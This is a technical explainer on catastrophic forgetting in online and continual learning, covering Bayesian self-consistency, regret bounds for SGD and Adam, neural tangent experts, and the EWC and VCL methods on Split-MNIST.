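Measuring forgetting by performance on old tasks would count all three falls at A as forgetting, even though B is evidence about the first weight and a good learner should respond to it. SGD's final prediction at A is the closest of the three to the observed value of 2, because SGD had fitted A perfectly, including the noise. The definition by Sanati and colleagues, outlined earlier, distinguishes lost information from justified revision.

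Let z be the learner's state, meaning everything that affects its predictions, such as parameters, optimiser settings and any stored data it still uses. Let z′ be its state after k further updates on outcomes drawn from its own predictions. The learner is *self-consistent* over k steps if

$$q(\text{future}\mid z) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,q(\text{future}\mid z')\,\big]$$

where q is its predictive distribution for everything after those k steps and the average runs over the simulated outcomes. The *propensity to forget* is the divergence between the two sides.

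The theorem that exact Bayesian updating passes this test holds for every k. It assumes that the learner updates by Bayes' rule without approximation, that it predicts with the posterior-weighted average of its models, and that its past affects its predictions only through its current state. The remaining assumptions are technical, and they ensure that the probabilities are finite and that the order of integration doesn't matter. For a single update and a discrete outcome y, the core of the proof fits on one line:

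$$\sum_y p(y)\,\frac{p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)}{p(y)} \;=\; p(\theta)\sum_y p(y\mid\theta) \;=\; p(\theta)$$

The fraction is the posterior weight of θ after outcome y, and p(y) is the probability that the learner draws y from its own forecast. The two p(y) terms cancel, so the average posterior equals the prior and the average prediction doesn't change. The calculation doesn't involve the true source of the data, so the result holds even if the model is misspecified.

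The learner with independent weights fails this test. Before any data, its forecast for the input (1, −1), which depends on the difference of the weights, has a variance of 3. A simulated outcome for the input (1, 1) gives information only about the sum of the weights, so updating on it should leave the forecast for the difference unchanged, as it does for the exact learner. But after the approximation the variance is 2, so simulated data about the sum has made the learner more certain about the difference. The learner passes if the simulated outcome is for (1, 0) instead, because the exact posterior then has no correlation to discard.

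In a similar comparison, Sanati and colleagues gave four observations in different orders to three linear regression learners with two weights each: an exact learner, one with a diagonal covariance matrix, and one that fits a point estimate by gradient descent. Only the exact learner reached the same result in every order, so the other two violated self-consistency.

### How much follows from the definition

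The theorem follows almost entirely from the definition. Self-consistency requires that a learner's current forecast equal the average of its later forecasts, weighted by its own probabilities, and Bayes' rule has that property by construction. Probability theorists call a sequence of forecasts with this property a *martingale*. The interesting question is whether violating self-consistency is a good definition of forgetting.

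There is a reasonable case for this definition. It doesn't need task boundaries or a test set from the past, and it doesn't count a learner as forgetful merely because the learner meets unexpected data. Sanati and colleagues also argue for it from requirements that don't involve Bayes. For example, forgetting should be a property of the learner and not of its environment, and it should include losing the ability to generalise to examples the learner never saw.

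However, the definition covers only information the learner already had. A learner that applies Bayes' rule in odd-numbered rounds and ignores the data in even-numbered ones is still self-consistent, even though it learns nothing from half the data. Sanati and colleagues leave this failure to take in new information as an open problem. They also ask whether exact Bayesian updating is the only non-trivial rule that avoids forgetting. In their appendix, they infer that approximate methods forget because these methods break an assumption of the theorem. That doesn't follow, because the theorem gives a sufficient condition for avoiding forgetting, not a necessary one. Each approximation has to be checked for forgetting, as with the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) above.

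Averaging over simulated outcomes can also hide large changes. Suppose the learner with three equally weighted coin models updates on thousands of tosses drawn from its own forecasts. In any one run, nearly all the weight ends up on a single coin, so the learner becomes confident without having seen a real toss. Each coin gets that weight in a third of the runs, so the average forecast stays the same and the measured forgetting is zero. This matters for the paper's explanation of why generative models get worse when trained on their own output, because a single training run can drift even if the average over runs does not. Such training actually performs the updates that the self-consistency test only simulates, and the paper calls its own explanation "tautological".

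### Measurements on networks

For neural networks, Sanati and colleagues estimate the propensity to forget by simulation. They make up to 1,000 copies of the network, train each for 40 steps on targets drawn from its own predictions, and compare the copies' average forecast with the original network's. The networks don't model their inputs, so the inputs come from held-out data. A regression network gives only a point prediction, so the researchers add a variance estimated from its errors on held-out data. Because these two choices affect the result, the absolute values can't be compared between tasks.

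They also tracked how forgetting changed during training. In a classification problem split into two tasks, it jumped when training switched from one task to the other. In a reinforcement learning agent that balances a pole on a cart, forgetting rose and fell with the agent's training loss.

Sanati and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that networks that forget somewhat more can learn faster. They measured training efficiency as the inverse of the area under the training loss curve. On a small regression task with 40 data points, forgetting increased with *momentum*, a setting that carries part of each step over into the next. Efficiency was highest at a momentum of 0.9, where forgetting was well above its minimum. When they varied the size of the network, the most efficient training again didn't coincide with the least forgetting. They conclude that approximate learners must discard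 some of what they have learned in order to adapt.

The evidence for that conclusion is only correlational. Momentum changes many things besides forgetting, and no experiment varied forgetting alone. Batch size showed the opposite pattern, with larger batches both reducing forgetting and making training more efficient. Forgetting levelled off at a batch size of about a quarter of the dataset. The efficiency measure also uses training loss, so it doesn't show that the faster learners predicted new data better. The results do support the weaker claim that the setting with the least forgetting doesn't always learn fastest. Exact updating has no such trade-off within its model class, because it takes in each observation fully and, by the paper's definition, forgets nothing.

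### The cost of the full matrix

For two weights, the exact learner stores five numbers: two for the mean and three for the precision matrix, whose off-diagonal entries are equal. As *Gaussian variational approximation with a factor covariance structure* (2017) notes, the number of matrix entries grows with the square of the number of parameters. A model with a billion parameters needs a matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, which takes four million terabytes at four bytes per entry, or half that if each pair of equal entries is stored once. The parameters take four gigabytes. Each new observation can change every entry, so the time per update also grows with the square of the number of parameters.

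A neural network's output isn't linear in its parameters, so even the full matrix would describe only a Gaussian approximation to its posterior. *Weighted Fisher divergence for high-dimensional Gaussian variational inference* (2025) notes that fitting such a Gaussian may be computationally prohibitive for large models, and that treating the weights as independent is a widely used alternative. A billion-parameter model then needs only a billion variances, but the approximation loses every constraint that links two weights.

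For linear regression, an exact learner could instead store all the observations and recompute the posterior when it needs a forecast. This takes less memory than storing the posterior when there are fewer observations than about half the number of weights, but memory use grows with each new observation.

There are also compromises between the full matrix and independent weights. Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks from streaming data*, approximate a network's precision matrix by a diagonal matrix plus a *low-rank* one, built from a small number of vectors. The cost per step is then proportional to the number of parameters. In the example with A and B, a single vector is enough to represent the exact posterior:

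$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A's input vector, (1, 1), preserves the constraint on the sum of the weights. With ten such vectors, a billion-parameter model would need about 11 billion numbers for its precision matrix. A long stream usually constrains far more than ten combinations of weights, so the learner has to merge or drop some constraints.

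## Gradient descent on a neural network

SGD stores only the parameters, so it runs on networks far too large for a covariance matrix. When the losses are convex, it has a regret guarantee on every stream. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) introduced this setting and the algorithm for it. The proof of the guarantee is short and uses convexity in only one line.

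### Zinkevich's bound

The learner's parameters θ must stay in a convex set in which no two points are more than D apart, and no gradient may be longer than G. If a gradient step leads out of the set, the learner moves to the nearest point inside it. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, uses step sizes of D/(G√t) and proves that on every sequence of convex losses

$$\text{Regret}_T \;\le\; \tfrac32\,GD\sqrt{T}$$

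With G = 1 and D = 10, the bound is 15,000 after a million rounds, or 0.015 per round.

The proof follows the distance between the learner and a comparator u. Write g_t for the gradient of the loss at θ_t. Convexity gives

$$\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(u)\;\le\; g_t^\top(\theta_t-u)$$

The left side is the regret in round t. A convex loss never falls below its tangent, so the loss at u can't be lower than the slope at θ_t predicts. **This is the line that uses convexity.**

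The next line describes what a step does to the squared distance from u. Moving back into the set can only bring the learner closer to u, because u is in the set, so

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-u\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert\theta_t-u\rVert^2 - 2\eta_t\,g_t^\top(\theta_t-u) + \eta_t^2G^2$$

If the learner does much worse than u in some round, the middle term is large and the step carries the learner towards u. It can't keep getting closer forever, which limits the total regret. Rearranging and adding up the rounds gives

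$$\sum_{t=1}^T g_t^\top(\theta_t-u)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\lVert\theta_t-u\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_{t+1}-u\rVert^2}{2\eta_t}+\frac{G^2}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t\;\le\;\frac{D^2}{2\eta_T}+\frac{G^2}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t$$

The last inequality requires step sizes that never increase. Most of the distances then cancel, leaving at most D²/(2η_T). With η_t = D/(G√t), the first term is at most ½GD√T. The second is at most GD√T, because the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T.

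Zinkevich's own theorem, as the blog post *Paper Summary* states it, uses step sizes of 1/√t, which don't require knowing G or D, but the bound for the same values rises to about 51,000. Hazan also shows that no algorithm can improve on GD√T by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if the losses come from a fixed distribution. If every loss curves upwards at a rate of at least α in every direction, step sizes of 1/(αt) give a much lower bound of G²(1 + ln T)/(2α), which is 74 after a million rounds if G = 1 and α = 0.1.

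### Where the proof fails for a network

The convexity line can fail even for a network with a single parameter w. Let the network's output be max(0, wx), the *rectified linear unit* or ReLU that many networks use, and let w lie between −1 and 1. Every item has x = 1 and a target of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. If w starts at −0.5, the output is 0 and the loss is ½. The gradient is zero because a small change in w leaves the output at 0. The comparator w = 1 has zero loss, so the convexity line would read ½ ≤ 0.

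Here G = 1 and D = 2, so Zinkevich's bound would be 3,000 after a million rounds. The actual regret is 500,000, because w never moves.

Larger networks seldom get stuck this completely, since almost any input activates some of their units. But the gradient only describes the loss close to θ_t, and the comparator may lie far away, beyond regions where the loss rises and falls again. Because the rest of the proof doesn't need convexity, gradient descent on a network still keeps the sum of the terms g_t·(θ_t − u) small, but that sum no longer bounds the regret.

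Ashok Cutkosky, Harsh Mehta and Francesco Orabona (2023) applied regret bounds to non-convex losses in *Optimal Stochastic Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization through Online-to-Non-convex Conversion*. Their online learner chooses the step at each round instead of the position. The change in loss over a step equals the step times the average gradient along it. For a given gradient, this product is linear in the step, and therefore convex, even when the loss is not. The method finds a point around which the gradients within a distance δ average to a vector of length at most ε. It uses on the order of 1/(δε³) noisy gradients, which is the best possible rate.

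Such a point is nearly stationary but can still have a high loss. The stuck network at w = −0.5, for example, is exactly stationary and has the highest loss it can have. The theorem also concerns one fixed loss function that the learner samples with noise, so it doesn't cover streams whose source changes. It also doesn't compare the learner with the best network.

### The error in Adam's proof

The condition that step sizes never increase caused a different failure, even on convex losses. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, is one of the most popular variants of SGD. It divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of recent squared gradients, so that parameters with small gradients don't move too slowly. The original paper included a proof that Adam's regret on convex losses grows no faster than √T.

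*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar, 2018) identifies the error in Adam's convergence proof. After a run of small gradients, the running average of squared gradients falls and Adam's effective step size rises, so the distances in the proof no longer cancel.

Their counterexample has one parameter x between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx in every third round, for some C above 2, and −x in the other two. With C = 3, the losses over three rounds add up to x, so the best fixed choice is −1. Ordinary gradient descent moves in the right direction, since its three steps are proportional to −3, +1 and +1. Adam moves in the wrong direction if it has no momentum and its running average gives the latest squared gradient a weight of 0.9. Once the averages settle into a cycle, Adam divides the gradient of 3 by 2.86 and the two gradients of −1 by 1.31 and 1.04,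 so its steps are proportional to −1.05, +0.76 and +0.97. These add up to +0.68, so Adam drifts to x = 1, the worst point, where its loss over every three rounds is 2 higher than that of the best fixed choice.

A weight of 0.9 is far from the usual setting, but Reddi and colleagues prove that the usual settings also have linear regret on some convex stream. Their fix, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest running average so far, which prevents the effective step from growing. Adam remained widely used anyway. The counterexample doesn't establish whether a training method has low regret in practice, which is an empirical question.

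### When forgetting breaks a regret guarantee

Forgetting can produce linear regret too. Suppose two tasks alternate in blocks of n rounds, and a single setting of the network's parameters fits both without loss. While the network trains on one task, it forgets the other, so each return costs c in extra loss before the network has relearned the task. There are T/n blocks in T rounds, so

$$\text{Regret}_T \;\approx\; \frac{c\,T}{n}$$

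This grows in proportion to T, and no sublinear bound can hold for such a learner. It may take a long time to show, however. With n = 1,000 and c = 5, the regret compares with Zinkevich's bound for G = 1 and D = 10 as follows:

| Rounds | Regret from relearning | Zinkevich's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 9 million | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| 100 million | 500,000 | 150,000 |

Total regret alone would not reveal any problem in an experiment of a million rounds. A better test is whether c falls from one return to the next.

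In linear regression, the error after a switch falls as the tasks keep alternating. In the earlier example, observation A has inputs (1, 1) and a target of 2, and B has inputs (1, 0) and a target of 0. The weights (0, 2) fit both. If SGD starts from zero and fits each observation fully before switching to the other, its errors at the start of successive blocks are 2, 1, 1, ½, ½, ¼ and so on. SGD forgets a little at every switch, but the total error from relearning stays finite however often the tasks alternate.

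The first demonstration of catastrophic forgetting, by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, also used compatible tasks. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a 1, and then on the 17 that involve a 2. The two sets don't contradict each other, but the network forgot the first as it learned the second.

Forgetting may do no harm if tasks never recur, even when regret is linear. Suppose every block brings a new task, and the learner incurs an extra loss of c while learning it. Its regret against a network that fits all the tasks is again about cT/n, but a learner with a perfect memory would have the same regret, unless its memory helped it learn the new tasks faster.

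### Networks wide enough to be almost linear

Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control*, recover a regret bound for networks by making the convexity line almost true. They call a loss ε-nearly convex on a set if, for all θ and u in that set,

$$\ell(u)\;\ge\;\ell(\theta)+\nabla\ell(\theta)^\top(u-\theta)-\varepsilon$$

The proof then works as before, except that each round can add ε to the regret. The extra regret can total εT, so ε has to be tiny on a long stream.

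The output of a very wide network is almost linear in its parameters near their random starting values. Consider a network with one layer of m hidden units, whose output is the sum of the units' contributions divided by √m, and keep its parameters within a distance R of their starting values. Each unit's contribution departs from a linear function of its parameters by an amount proportional to the square of the distance those parameters have moved. These squares add up to at most R², so after the division by √m, the total departure is at most proportional to R²/√m. The network can still change its output substantially, through many parameter changes that are each too small for curvature to matter. Researchers call this the *lazy regime*.

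If the activation function's slope and curvature and the loss's slope are all at most 1, then the result for this network is

$$\text{Regret}_T\;\le\;3R\sqrt{T}+\frac{2R^2\,T}{\sqrt m}$$

With R = 5, the set has a diameter of 10, and the first term is again 15,000 after a million rounds, or 0.015 per round. With 1,000 hidden units, the second term adds 1.6 per round, about a hundred times as much. The two terms are equal only at about 11 million hidden units.

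For deep ReLU networks, the requirements are far more extreme. Chen and colleagues measure the comparator class's flexibility by the largest k for which some network in the class can fit any labels on any k sufficiently distinct inputs. Their theorem requires a width that grows as the 36th power of k, which for k = 10 is 10³⁶ units, before counting constants, depth or input size. The regret bound also contains a term of order k³√T, which over a million rounds stays below T only if k is less than 10. These are sufficient conditions, and real networks may well need much less.

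The theorem also holds on streams that an opponent picks, it doesn't require the comparator to fit the data perfectly, and its proof works with any algorithm for online convex optimisation. It also limits the forgetting of recurring tasks. If the regret over a million rounds is at most 15,000 and two compatible tasks alternate every 1,000 rounds, relearning can add at most 15 to the loss per block on average, provided that some network near the starting point fits both tasks. This bound keeps shrinking as the stream gets longer, as long as the network is wide enough.

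In *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023) reduce the growth of regret from √T to ln T for squared loss. They add a small random perturbation to the network's predictions, which makes each loss rise fast enough around a single lowest point to allow larger early steps and much smaller late ones. But their general regret bound also includes twice the comparator's total loss, so it is logarithmic only if that loss is close to zero. They ensure this by making the network wide enough to fit all T items.

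Regret can therefore grow faster than ln T when labels are noisy. Suppose every label is 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip, which their assumptions allow. Measured by half the squared error, every learner has an expected loss of at least 1/8 per round, while a network that fits every label loses nothing. Expected regret is then at least T/8, so the factors that multiply ln T in the bound must also grow with T. Deb and colleagues find a similar problem in two older algorithms, NeuralUCB and NeuralTS. An opponent can choose data that make their regret bounds linear in T, even though the bounds appear to grow as √T, because they also contain a measure of the data's complexity.

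### Bounds on forgetting itself

Other theorems bound forgetting directly. In *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) study learners that train to the optimum on each task, with a very weak penalty for moving away from the previous parameters. They prove that as the penalty vanishes, the parameters point in the same direction as those of a procedure that moves, at each task, to the nearest parameters that classify all of the task's examples correctly with a margin of at least 1.

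In a linear model, the settings that solve a task form a convex set. Jumping back and forth between such sets leads to a point that solves every task, if one exists, as in the regression example above. In a network, the sets are generally not convex, and the procedure can fail with only four parameters. Schliserman and colleagues use the model

$$f(x)=(u_1^2-v_1^2)\,x_1+(u_2^2-v_2^2)\,x_2$$

and two tasks with one positive example each, at about (1/9, 1) and (1/9, −1). Setting u₁ to about 3 and everything else to about 0 solves both tasks. But the learner starts from zero, and the nearest solution to the first task is u₂ = 1. From there, the nearest solution to the second task has u₂ at about 0.5 and v₂ at about 1.12. Returning to the first task changes these two values again, and u₁ never moves. After every jump, the output on the other task's example is about −1, which is 2 short of the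 required margin, and the theorem guarantees a shortfall of at least 1.5 forever. If the tasks alternate, the cost c in the earlier calculation never falls.

The failure doesn't require starting exactly at zero, because rescaling the tasks produces the same effect for random starts in a bounded region. But the result applies to training to the optimum with a vanishing penalty, and ordinary SGD may behave differently. Schliserman and colleagues also prove that if a smooth network starts close enough to weights that solve all the tasks, its distance from such a solution shrinks exponentially as the tasks repeat in random or cyclic order. The greater the network's curvature, the closer it has to start. They suggest that large pretrained models may start close enough when developers fine-tune them on a series of tasks.

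Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, analyse SGD itself and don't assume a particular architecture. They only require that the loss have a slope of at most L and a curvature of at most β. When SGD takes a step of size η along the new task's gradient g, the loss on an old task with gradient h changes by at most

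$$-\eta\,g^\top h+\tfrac12\,\beta\,\eta^2L^2$$

The first term lowers the old loss if the two gradients point in similar directions. Adding up all later steps bounds the forgetting on the old task's training data. Zheng and colleagues then add bounds on the gap between training loss and loss on new examples, right after the old task and at the end of training.

The second term depends heavily on the step sizes. With β = L = 1, an initial step size of 0.1, 1,000 steps per task and ten tasks after the first, the second terms add up to 50 if the step size is constant. If the step size falls as 1/t and restarts at 0.1 for each task, they add up to at most 0.1. If it keeps falling across tasks, they add up to less than 0.00001.

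But the last schedule allows little learning. During the eleventh task, its step sizes add up to about 0.01, so the parameters can move by at most that distance, compared with up to 100 under a constant step size. The forgetting bound is so small because the schedule has almost stopped training. This differs from a network losing the ability to learn while its step size stays the same. The bound also can't be used to predict forgetting before training, because its first term depends on the gradients SGD computes during training.

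A more general bound comes from Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over models, Q_old after the old task and Q_new after the new one. For any kind of model and any λ > 0, its expected loss on the old task is at most

$$\text{training loss on the new task}\;+\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_{\text{new}}\,\Vert\,Q_{\text{old}})}{\lambda}\;+\;\text{disagreement}$$

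The disagreement term is large if some models in Q_old do much worse on the old task than on the new data. Friedman and Meir's bound is lower when the learner fits the new task while staying close to its old distribution. Once the old data are gone, the learner can't measure the disagreement term, but that term doesn't depend on Q_new, so the learner can still minimise the other two.

### A network as a mixture of its own parameters

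In the lazy regime, SGD also comes close to Bayesian updating. Benjamin, Pehle and Daruwalla (2024), in *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble*, show that a classifier with N parameters can be rewritten as a weighted mixture of N classifiers, one for each parameter. Start from a network with parameters W, change parameter i by a small amount Δw_i, and let z be the sum of the sizes |Δw_i|. To a first approximation, the changed network's forecast is

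$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\Delta w_i|}{z}\;p_i(y\mid x),\qquad p_i(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,W)\left(1+z\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta w_i)\,\frac{\partial\ln p(y\mid x,W)}{\partial w_i}\right)$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. Each p_i is a proper forecast if z is small enough, because changing a parameter only moves probability between labels. Benjamin and colleagues call these forecasters *neural tangent experts*.

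When Bayes' rule updates these weights, the factor p(y | x, W) is the same for all experts and cancels. If ℓ is the log loss on the new example, then multiplying out the rest gives

$$\Delta w_i \;\leftarrow\; \Delta w_i - z\,|\Delta w_i|\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_i}$$

after which the learner rescales the changes so that their sizes again add up to z. This is SGD on one example at a time, with a separate step size for each parameter and a projection at the end. The sizes of the parameter changes act as a running record of the posterior. As long as the experts stay fixed, the order of the data doesn't matter and the mixture passes the self-consistency test for forgetting.

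The mixture bound for a finite list also applies. With a million parameters and equal initial weights, the mixture's regret against the best expert is at most ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, on a stream of any length. That is far below the 5.5 million nats from counting all the settings of such a network, but the comparator is also far weaker. If z is small enough that each expert's probabilities stay within 10 percent of the starting network's, the best expert can beat the starting network by at most 0.095 nats per item. An untrained network with ten classes loses about 2.3 nats per item, so a regret of 13.8 nats against this expert is little evidence that the mixture has learned the task.

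Exact updating over these experts would also produce an odd network. On a long stream from a fixed source, Bayes' rule usually puts nearly all the weight on one expert, so nearly all of the change would go into one parameter. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that posterior weights are optimal only if the experts are independent and one of them is correct, and that a network's experts don't meet these conditions, though the lack of forgetting doesn't depend on either one.

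Real networks learn useful features by changing how their hidden units respond, and this changes the gradients that define the experts. The size of Δw_i then no longer measures how well expert i predicted earlier data, because expert i made different predictions at the time. Benjamin and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and found that the gradients soon lost their correlation with the initial ones, and the update rule with initial gradients stopped working. They therefore also consider a version that recomputes the experts around the current parameters after every step. With equal offsets for all parameters, the update becomes ordinary SGD with the average gradient subtracted. Each step now both reweights and changes the experts, so the proof that order doesn't matter no longer applies.

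The theory still predicts that momentum should increase forgetting in ordinary networks, because it counts past examples more than once. Benjamin and colleagues tested this on five tasks, each with the pixels of the digit images shuffled differently. The more momentum they used, the more the network forgot the first task, though the pattern was less regular when they reset the momentum between tasks. This result agrees with the regression experiment by Sanati and colleagues.

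Wider networks should forget less because their experts change less, but only if the optimiser resembles a posterior update. In the experiments, wider networks did forget less with SGD and the new rule, but not with Adam. Another possible explanation for the SGD result is that gradients from different tasks interfere less when there are more parameters. Adam differs from a posterior update in several ways, and the experiments don't show which of them matters.

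## Passing an approximate posterior from task to task

Split-MNIST divides MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into five tasks. A network first learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. When a new task begins, the network loses access to the old images. Exact Bayesian updating would not need them, since the posterior after the fifth task would be the same as if the learner had seen all ten digits at once. But the exact posterior is too hard to compute for a network this large, so the learner has to use an approximate posterior as the prior for the next task.

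### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which passes on a Gaussian with independent weights. For two tasks, A and B, Bayes' rule in logarithms is

$$\ln p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B) \;=\; \ln p(D_B\mid\theta) + \ln p(\theta\mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is minus the log loss on Task B, which the learner can compute. The second term, the log posterior after Task A, must contain all the information from Task A's data. EWC trains the network on Task A to get parameters θ_A, then approximates minus the log posterior by a quadratic function with its minimum at θ_A. This *Laplace approximation* replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on θ_A.

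EWC also needs to know how steep the bowl is along each parameter. For this it uses the diagonal of the *Fisher information matrix*. The entry F_i is large if small changes in parameter i strongly affect the network's predictions on Task A, and the learner can estimate it by squaring gradients. On Task B, the network then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i})^2$$

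The penalty pulls each parameter toward its old value, more strongly for parameters that matter more to Task A. Bayes' rule implies λ = 1, but researchers usually tune it.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on MNIST tasks that each shuffle the pixels differently. A network trained with plain SGD forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to all parameters equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and still remembered the first. They also trained agents on ten Atari games, with a score of at most 1 per game. Without EWC, the total score never rose above 1. With it, the agents learned several games, although they also had a short-term store of past play for each game and a few game-specific parameters. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the image experiments and again found much less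 forgetting with EWC than with plain SGD, though new tasks were learned slightly less well.

*Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) points out that the quadratic penalty is accurate only close to θ_A. Suppose a network has a single weight w and gives label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Every example in Task A has label 1, and training stops at w = 4.6, where the probability is 0.99. If training on Task B then moves w to −4.6, the probability falls to 0.01 and the loss on each of Task A's examples rises by 4.6 nats. With λ = 1 and the correct curvature at w = 4.6, the penalty is only 0.42 nats per example. If the learner estimates F from squared gradients on the observed labels, the penalty is 0.004 nats. A larger λ can compensate, but the right value differs between parameters.

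Sanati and colleagues also note that F measures how sensitive the network's behaviour is on only one set of inputs, so strongly penalising changes to the sensitive parameters doesn't guarantee that its behaviour stays the same on other inputs.

For a third task, a single set of springs centred on the latest parameters, with the stiffnesses added up, counts each earlier task once. Keeping the old springs and adding new ones centred on the parameters after Task B counts Task A twice, because those parameters are already a compromise with Task A. Suppose a parameter's best value is 0 for Task A and 1 for Task B, and both tasks have the same curvature. The correct compromise is 0.5, but springs attached to 0 and 0.5 pull towards 0.25, as if Task A had three times as much data as Task B.

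### Variational continual learning

*Variational Continual Learning* introduced a method of the same name (VCL) that stores both a mean and a variance for every weight. After task t, it looks for the Gaussian q_t that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[\ln p(D_t\mid\theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_t\,\Vert\,q_{t-1}\big)$$

The first term is higher if networks drawn from q_t predict the new data well. The second term penalises changes from the previous Gaussian. For independent weights, it is a sum with one term per weight:

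$$\ln\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+(\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{old}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{old}}^2} - \frac12$$

The squared distance between the means is the same quadratic penalty that EWC uses, with coefficient 1/σ². However, VCL learns σ by averaging the loss over a range of weights, while EWC measures the curvature of the loss at a single point. VCL also has no λ to tune.

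VCL would be exact Bayesian updating if the true posterior after every task were a Gaussian with independent weights. A neural network's posterior doesn't have this form, and the VCL paper warns that errors from repeated approximations may accumulate and cause forgetting. As a partial remedy, it proposes storing a small set of examples, called a *coreset*, and training the network on them again just before each test.

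On Split-MNIST, VCL averaged 97.0 percent accuracy after all five tasks, and about 98.4 percent with a coreset of 40 images per task. EWC averaged only 63.1 percent, and guessing would give 50. Synaptic intelligence, a relative of EWC that measures each parameter's importance during training, did best with 98.9 percent. On ten tasks with shuffled pixels, VCL did best with 90 percent, compared with 86 for synaptic intelligence and 84 for EWC. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) reported better results for VCL on both benchmarks. It also observed a pruning effect, in which training leaves parts of the network unused, and attributed it to the assumption of independent weights.

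### How errors carry over

Let r_t(θ) be the factor by which the approximation after task t changes the weight that exact updating would have given to θ at that step. After T tasks, the learner's posterior is

$$q_T(\theta)\;\propto\;\underbrace{p(\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(D_t\mid\theta)}_{\text{exact posterior}}\;\times\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}r_t(\theta)$$

The error from Task 1 is therefore still present after Task 5. Later tasks won't correct it, because they contain no images of 0 or 1.

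An approximation can leave too much probability on bad parameters, as in the example where w moved to −4.6 with almost no penalty, or too little on good ones. Suppose Task 1 leaves two equally plausible values for a weight, −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, but only 3 also works for Task 2. The exact posterior after Task 1 keeps half of its probability near each value. A single Gaussian fitted around −3 reduces the density at 3 by a factor of about e^199.

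The effect on regret follows from the proof for a finite list of predictors. If the learner updates exactly within each task and approximates only between tasks, its regret in log loss against a parameter setting θ with prior weight w₀ is at most

$$\ln\frac{1}{w_0(\theta)} + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\ln\frac{1}{r_t(\theta)}$$

Small approximation errors raise the bound only slightly. Over five tasks, the posterior is approximated four times, and if each approximation halves the weight of a good network, the bound rises by 2.8 nats. An approximation that leaves the network almost no weight can raise it by hundreds of nats.

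A Gaussian approximation can leave out some parameter settings without harm. For example, swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions, so the Gaussian needs to cover only one of these arrangements. The approximation does harm when it leaves out networks that make the same predictions as the others on the old task but different predictions on the new one.

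### Separate output heads

The high scores on Split-MNIST come from a *multi-head* network, which has a separate output layer for each task. At test time, the researchers specify which task an image belongs to, so if the image shows a 1, the network only has to choose between 0 and 1. A *single-head* network has to choose among all ten digits and may misclassify the 1 as a 7, which it trained on more recently. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) explains that single-head tests are harder because the network must distinguish these digits without ever having trained on both together.

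Multi-head networks also have less to forget. VCL updates the output layer for the digits 0 and 1 only during the first task, so later training can damage only the shared layers.

Farquhar and Gal compared the two kinds of test. With separate heads, all the methods they tried did similarly well. With a single head, VCL and EWC got only the latest task right. In a third test, they trained a single-head network but ruled out digits from other tasks at test time, and all the methods succeeded again. The networks could therefore still tell 0 from 1, but only when the choice was limited to those two digits.

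Farquhar and Gal also criticise the tests with shuffled pixels. A newly shuffled image looks like nothing the network has seen, so the network's predictions for it are uncertain. In most applications, new situations resemble old ones closely enough that the network makes confident mistakes.

Separate heads are reasonable when the task is always known, but Farquhar and Gal note that one could then often train a separate network for each task and avoid forgetting entirely. A single head also better tests whether passing on a posterior works, because exact updating would need no task labels.

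Kessler and colleagues likewise found that single-head VCL barely beat plain SGD on Split-MNIST. VCL's average accuracy was 33.0 percent when the network had to choose among all ten digits. A network that classified only the latest two digits correctly would score about 20 percent.

The choice of metric can also hide such a failure. Adel describes *average incremental accuracy*, which averages the scores after each task instead of using only the final one. A learner that gets the latest task entirely right and all earlier ones entirely wrong scores 100 percent after the first task, 50 after the second and 20 after the fifth. Its average incremental accuracy over the five tasks is 46 percent. Its *backward transfer*, the average change in accuracy on each earlier task since the network learned it, is −100 percentage points.

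### Sampling from the posterior

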